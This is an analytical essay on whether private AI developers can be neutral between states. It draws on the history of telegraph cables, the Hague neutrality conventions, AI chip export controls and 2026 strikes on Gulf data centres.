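# Whether private AI developers can stay neutral between states

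## What it means for a company to be neutral between states

A small number of private companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a home state, whose law governs the company and where it keeps its headquarters, leaders and main assets. Each also has customers in many other countries, its host states, some of which are rivals of the home state or of one another. Can a company in that position stay out of those rivalries?

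International telegraph companies were the first to face the question of neutrality between states. In 1868 the British Parliament gave the government an option to buy all eight domestic telegraph companies, and the government exercised it at once. The Act left out two companies whose business was the transatlantic cable, so whether the government could buy a company under the Act depended on where its wires ran.

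### How a cable company worked

A submarine telegraph company raised money from private investors, laid an insulated cable along the seabed and charged customers for sending messages quickly through it. *Submarine Telegraph Companies* (Harris 2024) reproduces figures showing that news from New York took thirteen days to reach London in 1860 and two days in 1870, while the time from Bombay fell from twenty-six days to three. The business was also very risky. Around 1860 a British committee counted 11,364 miles of cable laid, of which little more than 3,000 worked. Promoters responded by splitting a single route among several companies so that a broken section would not bankrupt the whole line. Each company might take one stretch of sea, for example, or one might make the cable and another run it.

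A telegram from London to New York travelled over Britain's inland wires to a coastal station, where a clerk sent it down the cable. Staff at a station on the American side passed it into that country's inland network. The cable company therefore needed a building, employees and a connection to the local wires at each end. It also needed a landing licence, which is permission to bring a cable ashore, from each government.

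Harris draws a hopeful conclusion from this layout. The cable lay on the high seas, outside any state's territory, so no government could in practice seize or regulate it. Only the coastal stations were exposed, and a company could to some extent move those to escape a strict government. Harris is right about the ocean but underestimates the importance of the coast. A cable with one end closed carries nothing, so a government that controlled a single landing point could stop traffic on the entire line. A company linking Britain to America could choose a different bay, but it still had to land the cable in Britain.

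### What an AI developer has, and which state can reach it

An AI developer's equipment is spread out too, though not in the same pattern.

An AI developer's dependence on states starts with chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, has its headquarters in the United States. Developers anywhere in the world therefore depend on a company under the US government's authority.

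Two states may have a claim on the data centre that houses a developer's chips. International law recognises a state's jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, which favours the host state, and over its nationals abroad, including companies, which favours the operator's home state. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that American companies operated 18% of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, but 48% by value of investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. These figures are rough because they rely on public reports and because no operator could be identified for about a third of the value. The paper also cautions that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on a government's means of enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. A developer that rents its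 machines may have to consider its own government, the operator's and the host state's.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Because weights are stored as files, a host state's police could in principle seize any copy kept in its territory. A developer can avoid this by keeping every copy at home, but that puts them all within reach of one government.

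Staff are subject to the law of the place where they work. Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president in 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages a court had demanded. They released him the next day.

The last is online access, which lets customers use a model that runs elsewhere. The home state has the most control here. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. On its face, this wording could also cover a company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government offices in allied countries lost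 access without warning.

The governments at either end of a cable could each close it. Today, a host state can block a foreign AI service within its own borders but cannot keep it running, whereas the home state can end it for every customer in the world. A developer also cannot easily relocate the way Harris's companies did when they moved their stations to a friendlier coast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

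### Digital Switzerlands

The idea that a technology company might be neutral despite all this can be traced fairly precisely to February 2017, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a security conference in San Francisco that the industry should become a "neutral Digital Switzerland". Companies would protect customers everywhere and refuse to help any government attack them. In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Smith summed this up as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense", and argued that companies had a special part to play because the things that state hackers attack, from submarine cables to laptops, are private property. His colleague Scott Charney had explained the commercial logic the year before, saying that when one country attacks another, Microsoft sees one customer attacking another.

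In *Digital Switzerlands*, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr (2019) finds two claims in the slogan. The first is parity, the idea that companies stand level with states instead of beneath them. The second is neutrality, which she treats as a rule of equal treatment under which a company will do for the US government only what it is willing to do for all governments. Based on that rule, company neutrality in the rest of this report means a company's policy of doing for or refusing any government only what it would do for or refuse all of them.

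The rule allows a company to grant or refuse states' requests, but not to make exceptions for particular states, especially its home state.

Apple supplied the best-known example a year before Smith's speech. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the protections on an iPhone one of the attackers had used, so that the FBI could get into it. Apple refused. It said in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that it had given investigators the data it had and complied with valid subpoenas and search warrants, but would not build a way around its own security. In court it added that once the tool existed for one government, others would soon demand it. Eichensehr reads this as equal treatment, because an exception for Washington would have forced Apple either to lose the trust of foreign customers or to give every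 government the same help. The court never ruled on the point, because the government paid a private party for another way into the phone and dropped its demand.

Apple had a commercial reason to be neutral as well as a principled one, because it made less than 37% of its sales in the United States in its 2017 financial year. Eichensehr doesn't treat the commercial motive as discrediting, and she notes that Swiss neutrality is also partly principled and partly strategic.

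In 2018 Microsoft led a group of companies, more than sixty by the following year, in a joint pledge called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. The signatories promised to protect all customers from attack, whatever the attacker's motive, and not to "help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". The pledge makes no exception for the signatories' own governments, but nobody has said who decides which citizens and enterprises are "innocent". The group's later *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* repeats its "no offense" principle but accepts that companies may give limited technical help when a government disrupts attackers under clear legal authority. Under the equal-treatment rule, that help ought to be available to any government that can cite a law authorizing its actions. The statement leaves open whether members would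 give it to all of them.

### Why a company is not Switzerland

Eichensehr accepts much of the case that technology companies are on a par with states. Facebook had more daily users in 2018 than China had people. Microsoft has gone to court to seize networks of hijacked computers, much as federal prosecutors do, and Denmark has sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley. But a company has no territory or police, states do not recognise it as one of them, and it cannot keep officials off its premises.

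Legal compulsion weakens a company's claim to neutrality. A company can be compelled in every country where it has assets and operations, so a determined government can force it to obey or leave. A neutral state such as Switzerland never has to leave its own territory to avoid obeying a foreign government. In 2017, a year after it turned down the FBI, Apple removed apps that people used to get past censorship from its Chinese app store, on the Chinese government's orders. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, defended the decision by saying that customers were better off if Apple stayed. Threatening to leave sometimes works. BlackBerry announced in 2015 that it would quit Pakistan rather than let the government monitor its network there, and the government apparently gave way. Such a threat depends on the government wanting the service more than the data, and on the company being able to do without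 the market. No company can easily make that threat to its home state.

Microsoft's more recent promises to Europe show how far a company can go within these limits. Microsoft (2026) promises to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services, in court if necessary, and has written this commitment into its government contracts. It also keeps back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners have a legal right to use if necessary. But if Microsoft loses in court, it must obey the order. It also discloses customers' data when the law compels it to, and under the American CLOUD Act of 2018 that can include data stored abroad.

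Eichensehr's remaining objection is that neutrality can excuse passivity, so a company that treats everyone alike can end up helping whoever behaves worst. During the Second World War, Swiss banks carried on business as usual with German banks, which may not have broken the law of the time but helped Germany obtain foreign currency for its war economy. She sees a similar passivity in the social media companies that failed to notice Russian agents using their platforms before the 2016 American election.

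She also doubted that the arrangement would last. A terrorist attack might bring the public round to the government's side, or governments might press harder, and companies would then find cooperation more attractive than resistance. She thought that American and European companies that defied their governments risked regulation, but not nationalization. The June 2026 directive suggests that regulation is enough, because Washington decided which foreigners could use Anthropic's models even though it did not own any part of the company.

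### Equal service, military work and neutrality in war

People use "neutral" for at least three different things, and arguments about AI companies often slide between them.

The definition above describes equal service, which depends on how a company treats governments relative to one another, not on what it sells them. An arms dealer who sold the same missiles to every army at the same price would qualify as neutral.

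Refusing military work limits what a company sells, but does not by itself make the company neutral between states. In 2018, after staff protests and resignations, Google said that it would not renew a contract to supply AI to a Pentagon targeting program. This would have made Google neutral only if it was also ready to refuse every other army and to treat governments alike in its civilian business. Microsoft said that year that it would compete for Pentagon work. When a reporter asked whether it would sell all the same products to the Chinese army, its president, Brad Smith, answered that this was "an issue we are going to have to work through". That was a fair response to a hard question, but a company committed to treating states equally would need a better answer.

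Microsoft's later conduct towards Russia and Ukraine fit "defense, not offense" but was not equal service. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company was already helping the Ukrainian government move its data from physical servers to the cloud to protect the data from missiles, as GZERO Media's *Brad Smith* relates. After the invasion, it suspended sales in Russia, according to ITPro's *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*, while continuing to act against Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations. In September 2025, Microsoft also disabled a set of services it had provided to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, as IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* describes. Whether refusing that unit a particular use was neutral depends on whether Microsoft would refuse the same use to any other army.

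Only a state can be neutral in the legal sense, which means taking no part in an armed conflict. This status brings duties of abstention and even-handedness, and it applies only while the conflict lasts. A company cannot acquire it by issuing a pledge, even if it keeps the pledge.

### The test applied

Suppose an AI developer headquartered in a country called Norland sells the same model to the governments of Norland and its rival, Sudria.

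Both tax offices want help with sorting returns. The developer offers them one price and one contract, and there is nothing to argue about.

Norland's army then asks for a version that will look for weak points in Sudria's power grid. The test is to swap the names. Would the developer build the same thing for Sudria's army, to use against Norland? Surely not, so it must turn Norland down. (It would also pass if it built the tool for both, which is a reminder that the test measures evenness and not restraint.)

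Next, each government asks for a tool to find holes in its own networks. The developer sells it to both, so it again treats them equally. But equal treatment can have unequal effects, because the tool will also find holes in the neighbour's networks, and Norland will gain more from it if it has the better hackers.

Finally, Norland orders the developer to cut Sudria off. Complying would not be neutral, because the developer would never cut Norland off on Sudria's orders. If it refuses, it breaks the law of Norland, its home state. It could at least treat the two states alike by withdrawing the model from both, as Anthropic did for a practical reason in June 2026, but a company cannot do that often and stay in business.

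A more general rule, that the developer obeys every lawful order from any government in whose territory it operates, would still favour Norland. Apple's practice with subpoenas and search warrants looks much like this rule, which has the same wording for every state. But Norland's orders can reach the weights, the directors and the switch that turns the service off in Sudria, while Sudria's can reach only an office, some local staff and perhaps a rented data centre.

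## Serving both sides in a war: the law, cable cutting and attacks on data centres

British cable companies faced something close to the Norland and Sudria problem in April 1898, when Spain and the United States went to war. Their lines linked Spain's colonies in the Caribbean and the Philippines to Europe, and both sides wanted to use them. Britain was neutral, and the Foreign Office asked the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers, whether a neutral government had to stop the belligerents' messages.

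### The rule for carriers

The Law Officers replied on 7 May. They knew of "little or no authority" on telegraph cables, so they reasoned by analogy with ships. When a neutral ship carried despatches for one side in a war, the other side could seize the despatches, and in some cases keep the ship too if it had carried them knowingly. But the ship's own government had no duty to prevent the voyage. They thought the same principles should apply to cables. A neutral government did not have to stop its companies from transmitting a belligerent's telegrams, but the other belligerent could protect itself by cutting the cable on the high seas or in enemy waters.

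They found it harder to decide about government-controlled cables, because a neutral government must not itself carry contraband for one side. In the end they applied the same rule, because a public telegraph office takes everybody's messages in the ordinary course of business and so does neither side a special favour. They also doubted that the office could pick out a belligerent's telegrams.

They made an exception for warships. A neutral port admits a belligerent's warship on condition that the ship does not use the port to further its operations. The neutral government should therefore try to stop the ship from sending coded messages or orders by telegraph, even over a private company's line. The captain could still send telegrams that had nothing to do with the fighting, and uncoded accounts of past battles for the newspapers. Britain had no general power over private telegraph companies,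 so its remedy was to hold the captain to the condition. (When the governor of Barbados censored the local cable office because a Spanish warship had called there, the Law Officers advised that he had gone too far.)

### The rule at work in 1898

In May 1898 Spanish commanders in Cuba and Puerto Rico exchanged messages with Madrid, some of them long and in cipher, over cables that passed through British Jamaica and Bermuda. The governor of Puerto Rico reported the American bombardment of San Juan this way. The United States did not protest. The traffic from Cuba stopped only when American forces captured the place where the Jamaica cable came ashore.

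American ships used neutral cables too. In late May a former liner serving with the US fleet took a report from the squadron off Santiago to Kingston, and the cable office there sent it on to Washington. The Navy Department cabled back an order to capture or destroy the Spanish fleet. The exception for warships seems to cover this traffic, unless the liner counted as a despatch boat, which the Law Officers had exempted.

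After the US government put the New York cable offices under military censorship, the two American companies refused to carry Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic. The British and French companies continued to carry them between points in British or French territory. Each company acted in line with its home state's position in the war.

The Americans cut cables from Manila to Hong Kong and from Santiago to Haiti, both inside Spanish waters. Their chief signal officer had decided beforehand that destroying a neutral's cable was lawful within enemy territory. Neither side cut a cable between two neutral places, though Spain for a time talked of cutting every transatlantic line.

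The Manila cable belonged to a British firm, the Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company. Commodore George Dewey defeated the Spanish squadron in Manila Bay on 1 May and proposed the same day, through the British consul, that both sides use the cable to Hong Kong. The Spanish refused, and he cut it the next morning. The company then made its own position worse on 10 May by sealing the end of the cable in Hong Kong, which was British territory, on the orders of the Spanish government, so that the Americans could not use the line either. When the US Navy Department later asked the company to restore the service, it answered that it was under Spain's orders.

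Repairs to this cable and another that Dewey's forces cut in the bay cost the company £912 5s. 6d., and Britain claimed the money from the United States. Britain accepted that the cutting was a proper military measure but asked for compensation as a matter of fairness. An arbitration tribunal rejected the claim in *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd* (1923). Under the company's concessions from the Spanish government, Spain could supervise the service and suspend dangerous messages, the stations had to be in state offices, and the company had taken on the risks in return for a partial monopoly and tax exemptions. The tribunal held that on those terms the company "could not act as a neutral, without violating its concession". It based its decision on this contract with Spain, even though the company's home state, Britain, was neutral throughout the war.

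Britain also pointed out that the United States had paid a French company for cables the Americans had cut in the same war. The tribunal answered that a government may compensate some foreigners and not others. It added that the French company had repaired its lines at the Americans' request, and that American naval commanders had used them to communicate with President McKinley.

Dewey's offer to share the Manila cable suggests why most neutral cables survived the war. Both sides needed them, so neither had much reason to complain when the other used them. An AI developer that sold to two armies might be protected in the same way, but only while both armies depended on it. A side with a good model of its own would lose little by attacking the shared one.

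### The Hague rules and even-handedness

Nine years later, governments wrote most of the carriers' rule into a treaty, the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907). Under Article 8, a neutral state "is not called upon to forbid or restrict" a belligerent's use of telegraph or telephone cables or wireless apparatus, whether the state or a private company owns them. Under Article 7, it also need not prevent exports of arms or anything else that an army or fleet can use.

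Article 9 adds that a neutral state may restrict either kind of business, but must apply any restriction impartially to both belligerents. It must also ensure that companies owning telegraph or telephone cables do the same. Under these rules, Britain in 1898 could have let its companies carry both sides' telegrams or stopped both, but it could not have stopped only Spain's. It would also have had to step in if one of its companies had done so. This is very close to the equal-treatment rule that defines company neutrality, except that here a state has to enforce it.

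A neutral state can be even-handed without treating both sides identically. *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (Tang, 2026) cites the lawyer Michael Bothe's view that the duty to be even-handed forbids only differences in treatment that the conflict does not justify. Neutral states also usually keep trading with each side as they did before the war. If Norland bought ten times as much as Sudria did in peacetime, it can normally continue to.

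### The cables in 1914

The Hague rules deal with neutrals and gave no protection to cables belonging to a belligerent's own companies. Westwood writes in *Electronic Warfare and Signals Intelligence at the Outset of World War I* that British planners decided in 1912 to begin any war with Germany by attacking its international cables. On 5 August 1914 a British cable ship raised five of them off the German port of Emden and cut them. The ship returned a few days later and reeled in several thousand feet of cable so that Germany could not repair the damage.

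The cables ran to France, Spain, Tenerife and New York. Without them, Germany had to send urgent messages by radio, which British codebreakers could intercept and read. Spain and the United States, both neutral, also lost their direct lines to Germany.

Britain and France later diverted parts of the German Atlantic cables to their own use, and the peace treaty of 1919 made Germany give up its rights in them. The treaty credited the value of the privately owned cables to Germany's reparations account, so the shareholders' property helped pay their government's debt.

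German warships attacked British cable stations in return. In September 1914 the cruiser *Nürnberg* landed men on Fanning Island, in the Pacific, to cut the line between Canada and Australia. In November a party from the cruiser *Emden* wrecked the station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean. The operators had already sent a warning, and an Australian cruiser came and destroyed the *Emden*. The Cocos station belonged to Eastern Extension, the company that had lost its Manila cable sixteen years before. This time its home state was at war, so it could not claim to be neutral.

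### Does the carriers' rule cover an AI developer?

Suppose an AI developer has its headquarters in Estmark, which stays out of a war between Norland and Sudria. Norland's army buys access to the developer's model, uploads satellite photographs and asks for a list of likely ammunition depots in Sudria. Does Estmark have to stop this?

The question arises only because Estmark is neutral. A company whose home state is fighting cannot rely on these rules, so they would not cover American developers in any war the United States enters. Lawyers disagree about how binding neutrality still is. Tang argues that every state outside an international armed conflict must start from neutrality, even if it thinks one side is the aggressor. Others hold that the United Nations Charter has made neutrality optional, or that a state may favour the victim of aggression. Either view gives Estmark more room to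 take sides.

If Estmark does have to be neutral, the next question is whether Article 8 covers computers as well as telegraphs. Most governments that have taken a position think it does for data in transit. *Neutrality*, a survey by the NATO-linked cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, collects their positions and those of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. Austria holds that merely sending data packets through a neutral country does not violate its neutrality and that the country need not prevent it. France goes further and accepts even the routing of a cyberattack through a neutral's systems, provided the attack has no effect there. Denmark is more restrictive and assumes that belligerents may not use infrastructure in a neutral state to engage in acts of war.

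Norland's request involves much more than transit, because the model created the list of depots on machines that the developer controls. Several governments distinguish between transmitting information and generating it. Costa Rica would let belligerents use a neutral's networks "solely for communication purposes" but says that the neutral must not knowingly allow hostile uses. The Czech Republic would bar a belligerent from using any computer infrastructure in a neutral state for military purposes, except public, openly accessible networks such as the Internet. An AI service that analyses targets for an army seems to be forbidden under both positions.

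The developer could reply that its service is open to everybody. The Law Officers excused the telegraph office because it accepted messages from anyone and gave no one special help, and a model that Norland's army rents on the same terms as a travel agency fits that description fairly well. The argument weakens if the developer builds a special version for the army or sends engineers to help. Article 3 of the Hague Convention is also a problem for it. Under that article, a belligerent may not keep using a wireless station it set up on neutral soil before the war if the station is purely military and not open to public messages. A private AI cluster reserved for Norland's army would look much like that station.

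According to Tang, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt treat malware as a form of communication and not as war material, partly because the attacker may not control its path and partly because a neutral state could hardly pick it out of passing traffic. Neither reason applies well to the developer of a hosted model. The developer's own systems receive the request, do the work and return the answer, so the developer has a much better chance than a network operator of finding out what the customer is doing.

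If the model is not a carrier, it is probably something that Estmark's developer exports, and Article 7 applies instead. Article 7 does not require Estmark to stop private firms from selling things an army can use. The second half of Article 9 requires states to make companies treat both sides equally, but it mentions only owners of telegraph, telephone and wireless equipment. The developer could therefore sell to Norland and refuse Sudria without putting Estmark in breach. If the law treated the developer as a carrier, Estmark would have to make sure that it cut off both armies or neither.

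Under the thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state must not supply war material "directly or indirectly". Tang reads this to include private sales that a government facilitates or approves, and judges war material by its effect on the fighting, not its form. Malware, intelligence and AI tools for choosing targets could all qualify, as could purely defensive help. Microsoft warned Ukraine about Russian software designed to destroy data, and gave it continuing intelligence on likely attacks, with the American government's endorsement. Tang argues that this went well beyond passing on messages, because Microsoft's analysts had worked out what the threats meant, and that it casts doubt on American neutrality. On this view, Microsoft's old formula of all defence and no offence would not keep the United States neutral.

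Tang's test is broad, and a lawyer who preferred Biller and Schmitt's approach would be less likely to find Estmark in breach. But there is older support for treating the sharing of intelligence as a breach. During the First World War, a Swiss military court found that two Swiss colonels had violated neutrality by regularly passing the army's daily intelligence briefings to Germany and its allies. A state is clearly responsible for its officers' actions, but its responsibility for a company's actions is less certain and depends on what the state knew and approved.

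A government that licenses foreign access to a model will find it hard to claim it didn't know about that access. If Estmark required a licence, as Washington did for Anthropic's model in June 2026, it would have to decide on both Norland's application and Sudria's. Tang accepts that export licensing is not partisan in itself. Under Article 9, however, it would be partisan to grant one belligerent's application and refuse the other's, unless Estmark could justify the difference. Estmark's control over its developer would therefore turn a commercial choice into a question of Estmark's own neutrality.

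### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The other half of the 1898 rule concerns how the enemy may respond, which became a practical concern in 2026 for companies that host computing for others. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran answered with drones and missiles against targets in neighbouring states. Within days Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing provider, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company described structural damage, lost power and water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026). People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

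According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS said in mid-September that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Most customers in the UAE had used backups to move their work elsewhere. In Bahrain, AWS had no way left to recover anything customers had not already moved.

Frontier developers also have plans in the region. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September. The article described the strikes as a large new risk for American companies considering investing there, but did not report why OpenAI had not signed.

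Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the sites because the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iranian news agencies then published a list of other facilities in the region, calling them "enemy technology infrastructure". According to The Intercept (2026), the list included Microsoft and Google facilities, even though Microsoft had cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit about six months earlier.

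### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines the law that applied to these strikes. An attacker may target only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

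A data centre usually meets the first test because of how an army uses it or plans to use it. Storing military intelligence or running AI that helps to plan operations would be enough, but storing personnel records for civilian officials uninvolved in the war would not. A contract between the army and the operator is not enough either, because the particular building has to serve the military. A site where an AI developer once trained a military model does not remain a target just because the army still uses the model, though a site that runs or updates the model for the army can be one.

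The second test depends on the circumstances at the time. Destroying one building gains the attacker less if the army keeps copies of its data in several places, but it can gain more if the army urgently needs the computers inside. Delay in sending data over long distances makes AI less useful in fast operations, so armies want the computers near the fighting, which can mean hosting them in a state close to the war.

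There is no public evidence that any army was using the AWS sites that Iran hit. Amazon, along with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, has a contract to supply the US Defense Department with cloud computing. Just Security also mentions reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude models, which presumably run on Amazon's machines, during the operation. But the department normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt about a building must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said that the attack was meant "to identify the role of these centres", but an attacker has to know a site's role before it fires.

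Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security makes no final judgment because the facts are missing, but its analysis implies that the attacks were unlawful if no army was using the buildings or about to use them.

If an army had been using a data centre alongside banks and hospitals, the whole building would be a military objective. An attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and must avoid harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. States disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian parts of a building that is itself a lawful target. The United States and Israel do not count such damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so under its view an attacker would have to weigh the loss of servers that it could identify as purely civilian. The American view gives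 American-owned data centres abroad less protection than the Red Cross view does.

A modern host differs most from a cable company in the harm an attack can do to its other customers. Engineers could splice a cut cable, but destroying a data centre can permanently erase the records of customers who may not know that an army was using the machines next to theirs. Governments are supposed to take feasible steps to keep military work apart from civilian services. South Korea runs a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon sells the Pentagon units that can operate on their own. But Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026, *In the Line of Fire*) think full separation may not currently be feasible for many technology companies, because a military customer often buys the same commercial product as everybody else. A developer that sells one model through one cloud to both armies and civilians would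 find it hard to tell an enemy which buildings to spare.

Staff can also lose protection, because civilians are lawful targets while, and only while, they take a direct part in hostilities. On the Red Cross's reading, an act counts only if it is likely to cause military harm, or death or damage to protected people and property, causes that harm directly, and is specifically meant to help one side against the other. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy could claim that employees who refine AI models for identifying military targets meet this test. The claim is contestable, because a general improvement to a model is only remotely connected to any particular strike. It is stronger when an engineer tunes the system during a campaign for a customer's current operations.

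A company that loses a data centre may have a better claim than Eastern Extension had, though against the state where the data centre stood. Hickey and colleagues point out that many investment treaties require a host state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investors' property, and that a company can sometimes take the state to an international tribunal for failing to do so. The same treaties often contain national security exceptions, which may leave the company little to claim during a war.

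## Permission to connect: cable landing licences and AI export controls

The law of war affected a cable company only once fighting had started. In peacetime, governments could control the company more simply, because it needed a landing licence to bring a cable ashore and a government could demand something in return for granting one.

### What a government could ask for

A government had no authority over what a cable company did in another country. But the company wanted a landing licence that only that government could grant, and the licence could include conditions the government had no power to impose directly. These might cover the company's prices or the rights it held across the ocean. Licences often also let the government take over the cable in a crisis.

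The United States used this power against foreign monopolies. In 1869 a French company wanted to land a cable in Massachusetts under a French concession that shut out competitors. President Ulysses Grant told Congress in 1875 that he had opposed the landing until the company gave up its exclusive privilege, and that he had insisted on equal landing rights for American cables in France. The lawyer George Grafton Wilson (1922), in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States*, traces American policy on cables back to 1869, though he notes that some official rulings departed from it.

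### The Miami cable

In 1920 the policy affected an American company, Western Union, which had made a contract with the British Western Telegraph Company. Western Union would lay a cable from Miami Beach to Barbados, where it would join a cable that Western Telegraph would lay from Brazil. Western Telegraph had a monopoly from the Brazilian government that kept American companies from running their own cable between the United States and Brazil.

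The US government objected to the British company's monopoly and to how the company used it. In July 1920 the Secretary of State, Bainbridge Colby, wrote to the President that American businesses had complained that the company delivered their messages late and revealed them to help British interests. *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the British telegraph museum PK Porthcurno, quotes the letter and follows the ship that was to lay the cable.

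The *Colonia*, a British ship chartered by Western Union, left the Thames on 15 July with more than 7,000 tons of cable. At Hampton Roads, Virginia, a Western Union representative told the captain that the licence had not come, but he sailed for Miami anyway. Britain then helped Washington stop the ship from landing the cable. The British embassy radioed the captain to suspend the work, and the US Navy sent four destroyers to patrol the Florida coast. On 6 August two American admirals and the British vice-consul in Miami came out to the ship. The vice-consul ordered the captain to anchor outside American waters, and the captain learned that the Navy could use force to stop him.

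One of the admirals, Edwin Anderson, pointed out that the Navy could do nothing about a cable laid outside territorial waters. Western Union therefore had the *Colonia* leave the end of the cable on a buoy, a little more than three nautical miles from Miami Beach, and lay the rest to Barbados. Although no government could stop a company on the high seas, as Harris argued, the cable was useless without the last three miles to shore.

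The company tried two workarounds. In late August it asked to lay a short cable between Miami Beach and Miami under the usual War Department permit, saying it needed this link for its Key West line regardless of what happened to the Barbados cable. Anderson refused on orders from the Navy Department. Western Union also proposed to splice the unfinished cable into one of its three existing lines from Key West to Cuba. The President revoked the permit for one of those lines and offered a new permit covering all three, which the company rejected.

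### Who won the lawsuit

The government asked a federal court in New York to forbid the landing at Miami, and to stop Western Union from carrying messages to or from Brazil over its Cuban lines. Judge Augustus Hand refused an immediate order, and the government appealed.

The US government lost again in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921). The appeal judges held that the power to permit or forbid cable landings belonged to Congress, which regulates foreign commerce. The government argued that Presidents had long exercised this power, but the judges found the practice too mixed to support that, since Congress had granted some permissions, Presidents had granted others, and companies had laid some cables with no permit. The judges were inclined to think that an existing statute gave Western Union the right to land. They told the lower court to dismiss the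 government's case, partly so that it could reach the Supreme Court quickly.

Western Union won in court, but the ruling did not get its cable ashore. On 27 May 1921, while litigation over the cable was pending in the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Cable Landing License Act, which gave the President the power that the judges had said he lacked. More than a year later the State Department was still refusing the licence. PK Porthcurno's account in effect says only that the courts ruled for Western Union and that the shore end was eventually laid.

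The Act makes it illegal to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written licence from the President. After notice and a hearing, he may withhold or revoke a licence if doing so would help secure landing rights for cables abroad, protect American interests in foreign countries or promote national security. The first ground turned Washington's negotiating tactic into law, because the President could now deny a company a licence in order to win concessions from a foreign government.

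### The price of the Miami licence

Washington wanted to end the South American monopolies, but that depended on more than one company. The British company had passed a resolution waiving its exclusive rights. The waiver would take effect only when all the South American governments concerned had accepted both it and a matching waiver by All America Cables, an American company that held similar monopolies on the continent's west coast. In a July 1922 telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes explained that the Miami licence was on hold until Argentina agreed.

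That month, the American ambassador reported that the Foreign Office believed the British company had met Washington's conditions, and had even approached the South American governments of its own accord. The Foreign Office asked what was left to do (Harvey, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*).

By then the dispute had spread to the Azores, Portuguese islands in the mid-Atlantic where American companies wanted landing rights. Britain was opposing them in Lisbon. A Foreign Office official told the American ambassador that Britain had paid particular attention to the objections there because they came from the same company that was suffering at Miami. He would not promise that a licence for Miami would end the opposition. Hughes denied that the two matters were connected, but he also had the ambassador warn Lord Balfour, who was running the Foreign Office,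 that Britain's attitude was bound to influence the United States.

The telegraph companies had planned to join two cables in Barbados, and neither had taken a side between Britain and the United States. To join them, the British company had to give up rights that Brazil had granted it. The project also needed Argentina's consent, which neither company controlled, and waiting for it could delay the last three miles of cable.

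### Renting American chips from abroad

AI developers need advanced chips, just as cable companies needed places to land their cables, and the United States has long required licences to send the best chips to China. These rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and training its models over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler's complaint that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

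On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, brought a rule into force to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or passes on a covered chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

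The rule measures computing power by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. "Significant" means more than 12 million units. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, is rated at a little under 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The leading developers train on many thousands. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

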